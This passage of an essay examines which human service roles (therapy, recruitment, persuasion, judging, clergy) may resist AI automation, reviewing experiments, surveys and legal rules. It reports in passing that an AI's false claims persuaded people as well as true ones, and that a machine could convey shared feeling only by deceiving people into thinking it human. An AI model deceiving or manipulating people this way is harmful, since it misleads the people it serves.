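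In an earlier essay, Imas described a version of this problem, in which demand could collapse because owners already had everything they wanted and displaced workers had no money. He thinks the desire for exclusive things makes this less likely, because owners would keep buying human work. Their spending would become wages, which workers could also spend on human service. So income would stay highly concentrated only if owners mostly bought other things, such as land or more machines. Trammell's account of status gives a reason to fear that they would.

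Ozimek relies on redistribution. If AI makes the country much richer, he argues, the government can afford to redistribute the money, and people with higher incomes will go to more restaurants and hire more personal trainers. He would add a wage subsidy to make such jobs pay better. He calls redistribution a political challenge rather than an economic one. A reader of the EIG essay found this ridiculous, given how fiercely Americans oppose the modest redistribution they already have. Another reader pointed out that the United States became much more equal between the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century and the 1970s.

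Trammell is fairly hopeful on this point. In a discussion of his post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, he guessed that most people would eventually live on investments or redistribution, whatever happened to wages. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily, partly because high earners might respond by working less. Robots would not work less if the income they produced were taxed, so full automation could lead to enough redistribution to reduce inequality. More people could then afford human service, though redistribution would not make them want it.

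Redistribution within rich countries would do little for workers elsewhere. Imas says his argument works best for the developed world, where rising incomes can pay for the move into relational work. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making commodities for rich ones, and AI would make those goods cheap. A garment worker who lost her job to a machine could not easily become a nanny or a waiter for customers on another continent.

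## What people choose when a machine offers interpersonal work

Imas and Trammell disagree about how much people will spend on human service as they get richer. Researchers can already test how strongly customers want a person to serve them, and in the last few years they have had AI systems comfort people, interview them for jobs and ask them for money.

The results can look contradictory because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a woman writes online about her father's recent death. She may prefer an AI's reply to a person's when she doesn't know who wrote either, but like it less once she learns that a machine wrote it. She may still go back to the machine the next night because it answers at once, while a therapist costs money and has no appointment until Thursday. Studies can measure how much people like a reply when its source is hidden, how much less they like it when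 they know a machine wrote it, or which option they choose when price and waiting time differ, but only the last determines whether the therapist keeps her clients.

### Comfort from strangers

People tend to rate AI's replies highly when they don't know who wrote them. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues collected questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients, and had an AI system answer the same questions. Medical professionals who did not know which answer was which preferred the AI's in 78.6% of 585 cases and judged it more empathetic (described in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). Physicians may write differently to strangers on Reddit than to their own patients, and the judges were not the people who had asked the questions. But AI also did well in a tougher comparison, with trained crisis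 responders. Outside readers rated its replies as more compassionate than theirs (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*).

Disclosing that a reply came from an AI reduces this advantage. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives and sent each a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes under a false label. People felt more heard by the AI's replies, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that when the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

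*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value an empathic reply less when they think an AI wrote it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from another person. Those participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. The difference appeared with short and long replies, with different delays and with different AI models. The studies did not test whether a real person would have written a better reply.

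Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many waited for the person, and The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reports that some waited for days. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people waited just so a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. Waiting is inconvenient, so these choices are better evidence than an opinion poll. But willingness to wait days for a free message doesn't show that people would pay for a therapist every week.

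Wenger and colleagues let people choose between human and AI comfort and told them the truth about the source. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in short scenes, many of them painful, and picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They then read and rated a reply from that source. In the fourth, people wrote about six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

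| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.9 |
| 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.8 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.2 |
| 148 adults online, on their own experiences | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.3 |

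In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, a pattern the researchers call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was mild. The human and AI decks differed only in the source of the replies, not in cost or time, and people chose the AI about two times in five. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Someone who picks a card twenty times may try the other deck out of curiosity, so we cannot use these percentages to estimate how many clients a therapist would lose.

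The ratings depended heavily on which humans the AI was compared with. It led research assistants by 0.8, but its lead over crisis responders and the better amateur writers was only 0.2. AI did not reliably beat this stronger group on two other questions, how connected readers felt to the writer and how authentic the reply seemed. A good therapist who could ask her client questions might do better still.

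Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Replies that seemed to take more effort made them feel more heard, and in two of the studies this link was stronger for replies written by a person. People seem to value human effort, but a kind sentence or two from an ordinary person may seem to take little effort next to a machine's careful paragraph.

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

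Susskind's example of the dying patient depends on the difference between cognitive empathy (understanding what somebody feels) and affective empathy (feeling it too). If he is right that machines can offer only cognitive empathy, we would expect people to accept a machine's understanding but still want a human to share their grief.

Rubin and colleagues instructed an AI to write replies that emphasised understanding the person, sharing their feelings, or caring about them and wanting to help. People rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but they found replies that expressed shared feeling or care more empathic when they thought a human had written them. This fits Susskind's account of where demand for people would survive, and suggests that a tutor who needs only to see why a pupil is confused is less protected from replacement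 than a hospice nurse.

However, participants who felt that another person had shared their feelings were mistaken, and the belief alone was enough to comfort them. Clients may be similarly mistaken about real therapists, who can say something sympathetic at the end of a long day without feeling much. If clients need only the belief, a machine could supply it, but only by deceiving them into thinking it was human. Participants in these studies also rated a reply as less empathic when they suspected that its human writer had used AI, so a therapist who drafts her messages with AI may lose some of the advantage of being human.

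Ratings also don't measure whether it matters to people that the feeling is really shared. Most people would not want a husband who only acted as though he loved them, even if the act were perfect and they never found out. Clients may likewise want real feeling from a therapist, or a dying patient from a nurse, and a seven-point scale would miss this because it records how a reply makes them feel. These experiments show that people doubt an AI has feelings, but not whether it does, and people could change their minds without any change in the machines.

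### When somebody else pays for the conversation

A therapy client can usually choose whom she talks to, but an employer decides whether a person or a machine interviews job applicants, and a charity decides which of them writes to donors. The applicant's or donor's preferences matter only if she refuses to take part.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to test AI interviewers on real applicants. The 48 job postings, for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, drew 70,884 applications (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

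Professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do better, but its interviews led to 12% more job offers, or about 112 for every 100 that the same applicants would have received after talking to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports an 18% increase in people who started work and stayed at least a month. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper adds that the people hired were no less productive. Transcripts suggest that the AI did well because it covered topics more consistently from one interview to the next than human recruiters did, still responded to what each applicant said, and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

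eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice took the AI interviewer, even though applicants rated it as significantly less natural than a person. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical glitches, and some applicants refused to continue. Applicants probably chose the AI for convenience, since they could book it sooner. People in Rubin's studies accepted a delay to reach a human, whereas these applicants seem to have accepted a machine to avoid a delay. They may value the conversation itself less than someone seeking comfort does, because for them the interview is a step toward getting a job.

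In the trial, the AI conducted the interviews and recruiters assessed the candidates, whereas many people expect machines to take over analysis while humans keep the conversation. Recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from the AI's interviews as notes from human ones. This division of work may not last, because a firm that trusts an AI to conduct interviews may come to trust its assessments too. It may also not suit other jobs. The trial covered one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of work, and a company trying to recruit a surgeon from a rival hospital would probably still send a person.

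Persuasion is harder to do by checklist, but AI seems to be even further ahead at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for a British policy, and the researchers measured how far the participant's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. It beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such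 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment used real money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

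Speed explains much of the AI's advantage in argument. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it for eight hours. Without those limits, it beat the same debaters by 4.1 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when restricted. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. An honest AI might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a dishonest one, provided it could find enough true claims to make.

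These experiments measured quality with the source hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so disclosure may do less harm when a message is meant to persuade than when it is meant to comfort. But people have to read a labelled message to be persuaded by it, and the researchers paid their participants to talk. A donor at home can close the window as soon as she sees that the message is from a chatbot.

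The results also may not apply to salespeople who know their customers. The participants were talking to strangers, in text, about small sums or matters of opinion, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople or trusted acquaintances might do better. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A charity that wants one donation already has the money by then, but a wine merchant who depends on the same customers coming back every Christmas would care much more about what they remember.

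### What people say they would hand over

Surveys can cover many more activities than experiments can. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area. For the main question, the researchers asked people to suppose that an AI could do the whole task and to rate how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

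Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, compared with 2.40 for travel, the highest. For mental health tasks, 31.8% of answers were "none" and only 10.0% were "the entire amount". People who were open to some AI involvement usually wanted it to help rather than take over, and one asked for "a sounding board". Learning had the fewest refusals, at 9.7%, and was the area where people trusted AI most. That may worry private tutors more than primary school teachers, because the tasks included practising a language and doing research, which adults can do without the supervision young children need.

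Trust was strongly linked to these answers. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in AI at 2.49 for mental health and 3.32 for travel. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more willingness to delegate, after adjusting for many other differences between people and tasks. By a rough calculation, if AI became reliable enough for people to trust it as much with mental health as with travel, the 0.9-point gap in willingness would shrink by about 0.4 points, leaving more than half of it. This is only a correlation, and wanting to use AI may lead people to trust it. Still, it suggests that fear of mistakes is not the only reason people are wary of AI therapy.

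The researchers also asked respondents what they would pay for an AI to do each task. The median for mental health was a single payment of $5, and 43.9% of answers were zero. The researchers did not ask what people would pay a human, so we can't infer that they would pay more for one. Someone who would pay nothing for an AI to suggest coping strategies might also pay nothing for a person to do it.

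Survey answers may overstate people's preference for humans because respondents don't have to pay or wait for one. Wheeler and colleagues did not tell people how a human therapist's fee compared with the AI's, or that they would have to wait, say, three months for the therapist. People may also have a clumsy chatbot in mind when they answer. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, perhaps because experience had reassured them, although people who like AI are also more likely to have tried it. Even after trying both, people may misjudge what suits them, as Wenger's participants may have done when they chose humans but rated the machine higher. People may also say they would want a person to comfort them because that feels like the decent answer.

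Sampling can also bias results in the other direction, toward accepting AI. All of Wheeler's respondents had used AI and almost 62% had a positive attitude to it, so they were probably readier to delegate than most Americans. Many studies of comfort with AI recruit through online survey platforms, whose users are at ease typing to strangers. Elderly widowers who rarely use a computer might prefer a human nurse much more strongly than the people in any of these samples.

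In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to do tasks they currently did themselves. Workers rated each task from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), after thinking about their enjoyment of it and the risk to their jobs. The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but reached 4 for only about 7%.

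The 46.1% is a share of tasks, not the share of workers who want AI to replace them or the share of work they would give up. The most common reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work. A social worker, for example, might hand over her case notes so that she could spend longer with families. The researchers included only tasks that people can do on a computer, which leaves out bathing a patient or calming a toddler.

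Surprisingly few workers raised concerns about losing the human touch. When the researchers asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of those, 45% mentioned distrust of AI, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3%, or less than 5% of everyone surveyed, said that AI lacked human qualities. The question did not ask about the human side of their jobs, so workers may have taken it for granted. Workers who want to keep a role for humans also need influence over their employers, whereas customers can take their money elsewhere.

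### What a long relationship might add

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Participants in the comfort studies read short replies from strangers, and a typical policy conversation in Hackenburg's study took 14 minutes. No participant had confided in the same person over months. If much of what a client pays a therapist for builds up over years, participants would see very little of it in a single reply.

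Some benefits seem to require neither a long relationship nor a human. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe research in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and felt better for it, whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. Putting a problem into words may help no matter who is listening. A client who goes to therapy mainly to do that could switch to a machine and lose little.

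A long human relationship can also show people that someone has set aside limited time for them. A therapist has only so many hours, so a client who has seen her every Tuesday for three years knows that she has kept that hour for him. Wenger and colleagues discuss the related idea that effort shows people how much they matter because the other person gives something up. An AI that can talk to a million people at once gives up nothing to talk to one more. One of its replies may seem to show more effort than a student's, but a client who used it for years might notice that it would have done the same for anyone.

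But people may also come to prefer the machine over time. An AI could remember every session and answer at three in the morning, and it would not get tired or retire. Wenger's team point out that people already use chatbots such as Replika as friends or romantic partners, and that good experiences with AI seem to make people less reluctant to use it. A client who had confided in the same AI for three years might be as unwilling to leave it for a human therapist as she would be today to leave a human one.

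A fair test would compare a therapist and an AI that had both known their clients for a year, then raise the therapist's fee and see which clients left. It would also need to follow people who had never had a human therapist, because a generation that first talked about its troubles with a machine might not see using an AI as giving up a human therapist.

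## Roles that people think it wrong to give to a machine

A woman who simply prefers a human therapist may not mind if her neighbour confides in a chatbot. But if she thinks it wrong for a machine to treat people in distress, she may want to stop clinics from offering one to anybody. Moral objections can therefore keep a role human even where most customers would choose the machine. They also matter for roles such as judging, because a defendant who prefers a human judge cannot take his case to a different court to get one.

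### Which jobs Americans would refuse to automate

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) tried to separate this refusal from doubts about whether the technology works. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated some of the occupations twice, first for today's AI and then for a hypothetical AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations on the first rating and 58% on the second. Friis and Riley call an objection performance-based if it fades as AI improves and principle-based if it remains however good the AI becomes.

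Friis and Riley also built a scale of moral repugnance, from 1 to 7. It measures the belief that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits, and covers concerns such as betrayal and human dignity, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, administrative law judges and hearing officers 5.62, and athletes 5.52. File clerks scored 2.17. Friis and Riley class 12% of the occupations, about 113, as off-limits. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) names funeral directors and artists among them.

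The exact order of the occupations means little because each one received only about 25 of the survey's 23,570 ratings. If answers typically differ by two points from one person to the next, an average of 25 ratings could easily be off by 0.8. An error of that size could put athletes above clergy, but it is far too small to put file clerks above them. The percentages count each occupation once, however many people work in it, so they aren't shares of the workforce.

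Athletes are an odd entry on a list of moral prohibitions, because a robot sprinter wrongs nobody. People may have given the role a high score because a race between robots would miss the point of athletics. That objection is closer to a preference than to a moral one. Some of the repugnance towards AI artists may be similar.

Respondents also withheld support for automating many occupations even though they did not find the idea repugnant. Even when the AI was described as better and cheaper, they did not support automating 42% of occupations, including baker, sports medicine physician and nuclear reactor operator. No obvious moral principle reserves baking for humans. Respondents may have worried about bakers' livelihoods, or they may just like bakeries. They may not have believed that AI would run reactors better, because asking people to imagine a machine that outperforms humans does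 not make them trust it.

Respondents objected to AI replacing people in these roles. SUFE reports that 94% favoured using today's AI to help people do their jobs, and almost 96% favoured it when the survey described more advanced AI. Most of them would therefore presumably let a vicar use AI to keep the parish accounts, provided it didn't replace the vicar.

Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public resists automating tend to pay more and to employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers. Moral objections to automation could therefore protect the jobs of many people who are already fairly well off, but not those of file clerks and switchboard operators.

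### What people object to

A single repugnance score cannot show why somebody objects. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to rate how acceptable they found various uses of AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). For each use, participants also ticked any of five descriptions they thought applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability.

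| What the AI would do | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Care for children, as a robot | 1.89 | 86% | 78% | 47% |
| Decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judge small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Give spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 73% | 20% |
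| Act as someone's main psychologist | 3.14 | 81% | 42% | 31% |
| Issue traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 25% | 52% |
| Give emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% | 20% |

Most people thought an AI judge would be dangerous, but only a third thought so of an AI spiritual guide. People mostly found the guide unnatural. Better technology should therefore increase acceptance of AI judges more than acceptance of AI spiritual guides.

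The researchers' statistical model gives a rough idea of how much more. For uses by organisations, the model predicts

$$\text{acceptability} = 5.92 - 1.64R + 1.05B - 2.27D - 2.62U - 0.99A$$

where each letter is the share of people who ticked a description: risky ($R$), beneficial ($B$), dishonest ($D$), unnatural ($U$) and reducing accountability ($A$). For criminal sentencing the formula gives 1.83, very close to the actual rating. If nobody thought the AI risky, $R$ would fall to zero and the prediction would rise to 3.3, still short of the neutral 4. It would pass 4 only if almost everybody also saw a benefit. A separate formula for personal uses puts spiritual guidance at 3.0, and removing all the risk raises that only to 3.3.

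These figures illustrate the pattern but are not forecasts. The model describes how ratings differ among 40 uses of AI today, and people's opinion of one use might not follow the same pattern as it became safer. The estimated effect of benefit in organisations is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Still, the calculation suggests that fear accounts for much, but not all, of the hostility to AI judges.

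The two surveys seem to disagree about religion, but they asked different questions. Clergy had one of the highest repugnance scores in Friis and Riley's survey, which asked about automating the occupation, while Eriksson and colleagues found that people thought AI spiritual guidance more acceptable than AI sentencing or robot childcare. Someone who asks a chatbot about God is making a private choice that leaves her church's minister in place, whereas automating the clergy would take the minister away from everybody else too. Similarly, people found it acceptable to turn to AI for support in a crisis, though Friis and Riley's respondents objected strongly to automating therapists. People may tolerate a machine doing part of a role for those who want it, yet object to machines replacing the people in that role altogether.

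### Whether objectors would hold out

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Psychologists treat this as a mark of moral conviction. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* explains that people see such beliefs as facts about right and wrong that apply to everyone, and resist weighing them against drawbacks and benefits.

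This is compatible with the large shift that Friis and Riley found, because Oldemburgo de Mello's result concerns a minority of people, while theirs concerns the public's view of each occupation. Public support for automating a job can rise a great deal even if a small group does not change its view.

It is less clear what these opponents object to. According to a research summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, a single underlying attitude best explained people's views of all four uses (art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions). People who thought AI art was wrong tended to think AI legal tools were wrong too. If so, some people who say that a defendant deserves a human judge may be objecting to AI in general, and would object almost as strongly to an AI illustrator.

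The respondents might not act on these convictions. Riley warns in SUFE's article that hypothetical answers are easy to give, and that people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts to happen. The surveys could therefore overstate acceptance, but they could equally overstate refusal, since respondents gave up nothing by refusing.

The best evidence that people act on these moral views comes from their own use of AI. The summary reports that moralising AI one standard deviation more strongly predicted 42% less actual use, even where AI would have benefited the person. The attitude preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days, which makes it less likely that people were inventing principles to explain existing habits. Moral convictions can also cost people money. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions in Predicting Attitudes* cites research in which people with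 strong moral views about Wal-Mart's business practices paid more for goods. But avoiding a chatbot is easier than paying a human therapist every week, and neither finding shows how people would vote on AI judges.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which about 1,500 US adults choose between human decision-makers and AI, either in court or in control of weapons. Participants first say whether they would accept an AI that performs exactly as well as people. The researchers then raise the AI's performance advantage in steps from 1% to 100%, and do the same for equal treatment and cost. Anyone who refuses at every level counts as a "never-switcher". The results would show how many people who object to an AI judge would accept one after a 10% improvement, and how many are never-switchers.

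Participants can also give up part of a bonus of at most 75 cents to change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such AI. The researchers will carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant, so giving up the bonus costs about a twentieth of a cent on average. That is almost nothing, though the researchers treat the choice as a costly sign of conviction.

Moral attitudes may also change as younger generations replace older ones. In a poll described in Boston University's *Survey* (2022), Americans aged 18 to 34 were over 30 percentage points more receptive than those over 55 to AI replacing trial judges, spiritual advisers and leaders of congregations. The poll was taken two months before ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps young people will become more protective of these roles as they raise children and bury their parents. If they don't, even opposition that no argument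 could change may disappear as older generations die.

### Who answers for a mistake

Surveys can show that people object to AI judges, but not whether they are right to. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* warns that even professional ethicists may have an emotional reaction first and find reasons for it later. It cites experiments in which people condemned harmless violations of food and sexual taboos but could not explain what was wrong with them. The arguments therefore need careful examination, though a reason found after the reaction may still be a good one. A useful test, from Susskind's question about outcomes, is whether the argument would still hold if the machine's results were far better than a person's.

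One common argument is that only a person can be held responsible. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI, states that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who makes free decisions and accepts the consequences. It concludes that decisions about a patient's treatment must always remain with a person. If a doctor's carelessness kills a child, the parents can demand an explanation and see her lose her licence. They could have a machine switched off for the same mistake, but it would not lose a career or feel shame.

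Part of this argument does depend on results. We punish careless doctors partly to make other doctors careful, and a machine that was already far more careful would not need the threat. Compensation doesn't require a guilty person, since a hospital or its insurer can pay.

The rest of the argument is stronger. Even if a machine made one fatal mistake where doctors made a hundred, the parents of the child who died might feel that somebody owed them an answer. That person could be the hospital director who chose the system and decided how to use it, even if the director played no part in the diagnosis. So the argument is a reason to keep somebody answerable for the machine, but that might mean one director where there used to be fifty doctors. It could even be unfair to keep a doctor in the role just to have somebody answerable, if all she did was sign diagnoses she couldn't improve and take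 the blame when they were wrong.

The argument seems even weaker for judges. In the United States, a person wrongly sent to prison generally cannot sue the judge, even if she was careless, but he can read her reasons and appeal to a higher court. A machine could also give reasons, perhaps more accurate ones, because people are not always aware of what influenced them.

### Judgment by a fellow human

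The philosopher John Tasioulas offers an argument against machine judges that doesn't rely on blame. He writes that there is solidarity between a human judge and the person she judges, because both have a rational nature and the opportunity to exercise it. The judge could one day be a defendant herself. She knows what temptation is like, and she knows what ten years in prison would take from someone because she too has only one life. A machine could never undergo the sentence it imposed, though it might predict the sentence's effect more accurately.

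Better outcomes from a machine would not refute the argument from solidarity, because solidarity was never supposed to produce better outcomes. But they would increase the harm done by keeping human judges. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly convict 2. Keeping the human judges then means convicting 18 more innocent people per 1,000 defendants for the sake of a relationship between judge and judged that most of those 18 would surely give up to go free.

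If we owe the defendant a human judge, he should be able to decline her, as he can decline a lawyer. If we owe her to the community instead, perhaps because a punishment should express what its members think of the crime, his wishes don't settle the matter. But then an innocent man may go to prison because of a mistake a machine would not have made, and I find it hard to justify that to him on the grounds that other people want to feel their justice is human.

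Solidarity also depends on how human judges behave. It is easiest to believe in when a judge listens for a week before passing sentence, and much harder when she has forty cases on her list and gives each a few minutes. Anyone who takes Tasioulas's argument seriously should want to change courts that rush cases this way, whether or not a machine is available.

### Acts that need a person

Some acts may count only if a person does them. If a man hurts his sister and sends a machine to apologise, she hasn't received an apology, even a poor one. The test about outcomes doesn't apply here, because the outcome she wants is for him to apologise.

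Absolution is the clearest religious case. Under Catholic canon law, only a priest can administer the sacrament of penance. A machine could listen to a confession and repeat the words of absolution perfectly, but the Church teaches that this would absolve nobody. A priest can absolve even if he is bored, badly educated and hard of hearing, so a sinner who accepts this teaching has no reason to compare his abilities with the machine's.

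The argument for keeping human priests applies only to believers who accept the doctrine, and only to the sacraments. Many Protestants believe that God forgives them directly, so they don't need a human to pronounce it. Even a Catholic priest spends most of his week on other work, such as sermons, school and hospital visits, and building repairs. Software could take over much of this and leave him the sacraments. Eleven parishes might then share one priest, who would travel between them to give the sacraments. Priests would still be human, but there would be far fewer of them.

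Consolation is a harder case. *Antiqua et nova* denies that any AI can truly experience empathy, and if consoling somebody means sharing her grief, then a machine can't console her. But Rubin and colleagues found that merely believing a person wrote a reply can comfort people, so only the sharing of grief requires a person. Comfort may be enough for a widow who wants to sleep tonight, but it won't be enough for one who wants somebody else to miss her husband.

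A guilty verdict makes someone guilty in law because of the office held by whoever delivers it, so unlike some other acts, it does not inherently need a person. A professor of criminal law who shouts "guilty" from the public gallery convicts nobody, because she does not hold that office. A legislature could give a machine the power to convict, as it has given that power to judges. Whether it should depends on the other arguments.

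### The judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that we should be willing to accept an AI as a judge if the opinions it writes are at least as persuasive as the average human's. To test this, he proposed that the AI and a group of ordinary human practitioners each write opinions, and that a panel of experts evaluate them without knowing which were the AI's. He thought we should look at the result and not worry about whether the machine understands or feels anything, just as we would with a machine that diagnosed diseases.

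Volokh was right that we have little access to the minds of human judges either. But persuasiveness now looks like a poor test of a good decision, since AI's false claims persuaded people about as well as its true ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An AI that can write a convincing opinion for either side would pass Volokh's test however it decided the case. Expert lawyers would be harder to fool than the public, and an aligned AI wouldn't try to fool them, but cases where later evidence, such as DNA, has shown what happened would be a better test.

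*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports experiments in which people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when people could follow its reasoning. It seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it couldn't understand the parties. This is awkward for Tasioulas, because the participants seemed to care more about getting the right answer than about a fellow human's understanding. But they were reading about other people's cases, and someone waiting to hear whether he will see his children might feel differently.

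Views of AI also depend on which part of a judge's work it does. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish between making a moral decision and upholding a rule that someone else has made. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans at upholding rules because they thought it had no ulterior motives. The studies concerned consumers and companies, but the ratings in Eriksson's survey follow a similar pattern. People were close to neutral about AI that issues traffic tickets, where the rule settles nearly everything, and most hostile to AI that decides the length of prison sentences.

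If governments followed this pattern, machines would first decide parking fines, then unpaid invoices, then small claims, and human judges would keep the cases that call for mercy or a new interpretation of the law. The judge's role would stay human but shrink, because most disputes are routine. This arrangement might also be hard to sustain, because new judges learn on small cases. If machines decided all of those, it is not obvious who would be fit to hear a murder trial in thirty years.

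Official rules so far leave judicial decisions to people. Guidance for judges in England and Wales lets them use AI for some tasks, such as summarising text, but holds them personally responsible for what they issue in their names. According to the preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court went further in December 2022, when it barred AI from making decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. This rule makes a principle-based objection official policy, though the court could repeal it.

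Private arbitration avoids much of the moral difficulty, because the parties choose who decides. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it. Two building firms that disagree about the cost of a delayed roof probably want a quick, cheap and accurate decision more than solidarity. If they came to trust the drafts, they might well question paying for a human arbitrator, though some countries require one by law. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

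If two firms agree to use an AI arbitrator, their agreement carries moral weight because either could have refused. It carries much less when a customer clicks "accept" on a phone contract that sends every complaint to an AI arbitrator. Defendants in criminal courts would face more pressure to consent. Most convictions in the United States already come from guilty pleas, in which defendants give up their trial, often in return for a lighter sentence. A state that wanted to save money could similarly offer lighter sentences to defendants who accepted a machine judge. A defendant who had a right to a human judge, but faced two more years in prison if he used it, might reasonably give up that right.

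## Laws that reserve a role for a person

A law can reserve a role for people even when clients want a machine. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned offering AI therapy to the public, so a resident who would rather confide in software than in a stranger has to find a product that its maker doesn't call therapy. Older laws already allow only licensed people to work as lawyers, doctors or nurses. Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect the public from quacks, and some are now rewriting them to account for machines.

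### How a reservation works

A typical licensing law defines an act, such as diagnosing illness, and forbids anyone without a licence to do it. Only a human can get the licence, because it requires a degree and an exam. Other clauses bar unlicensed people from using a title such as "doctor" and let an agency or board punish offenders.

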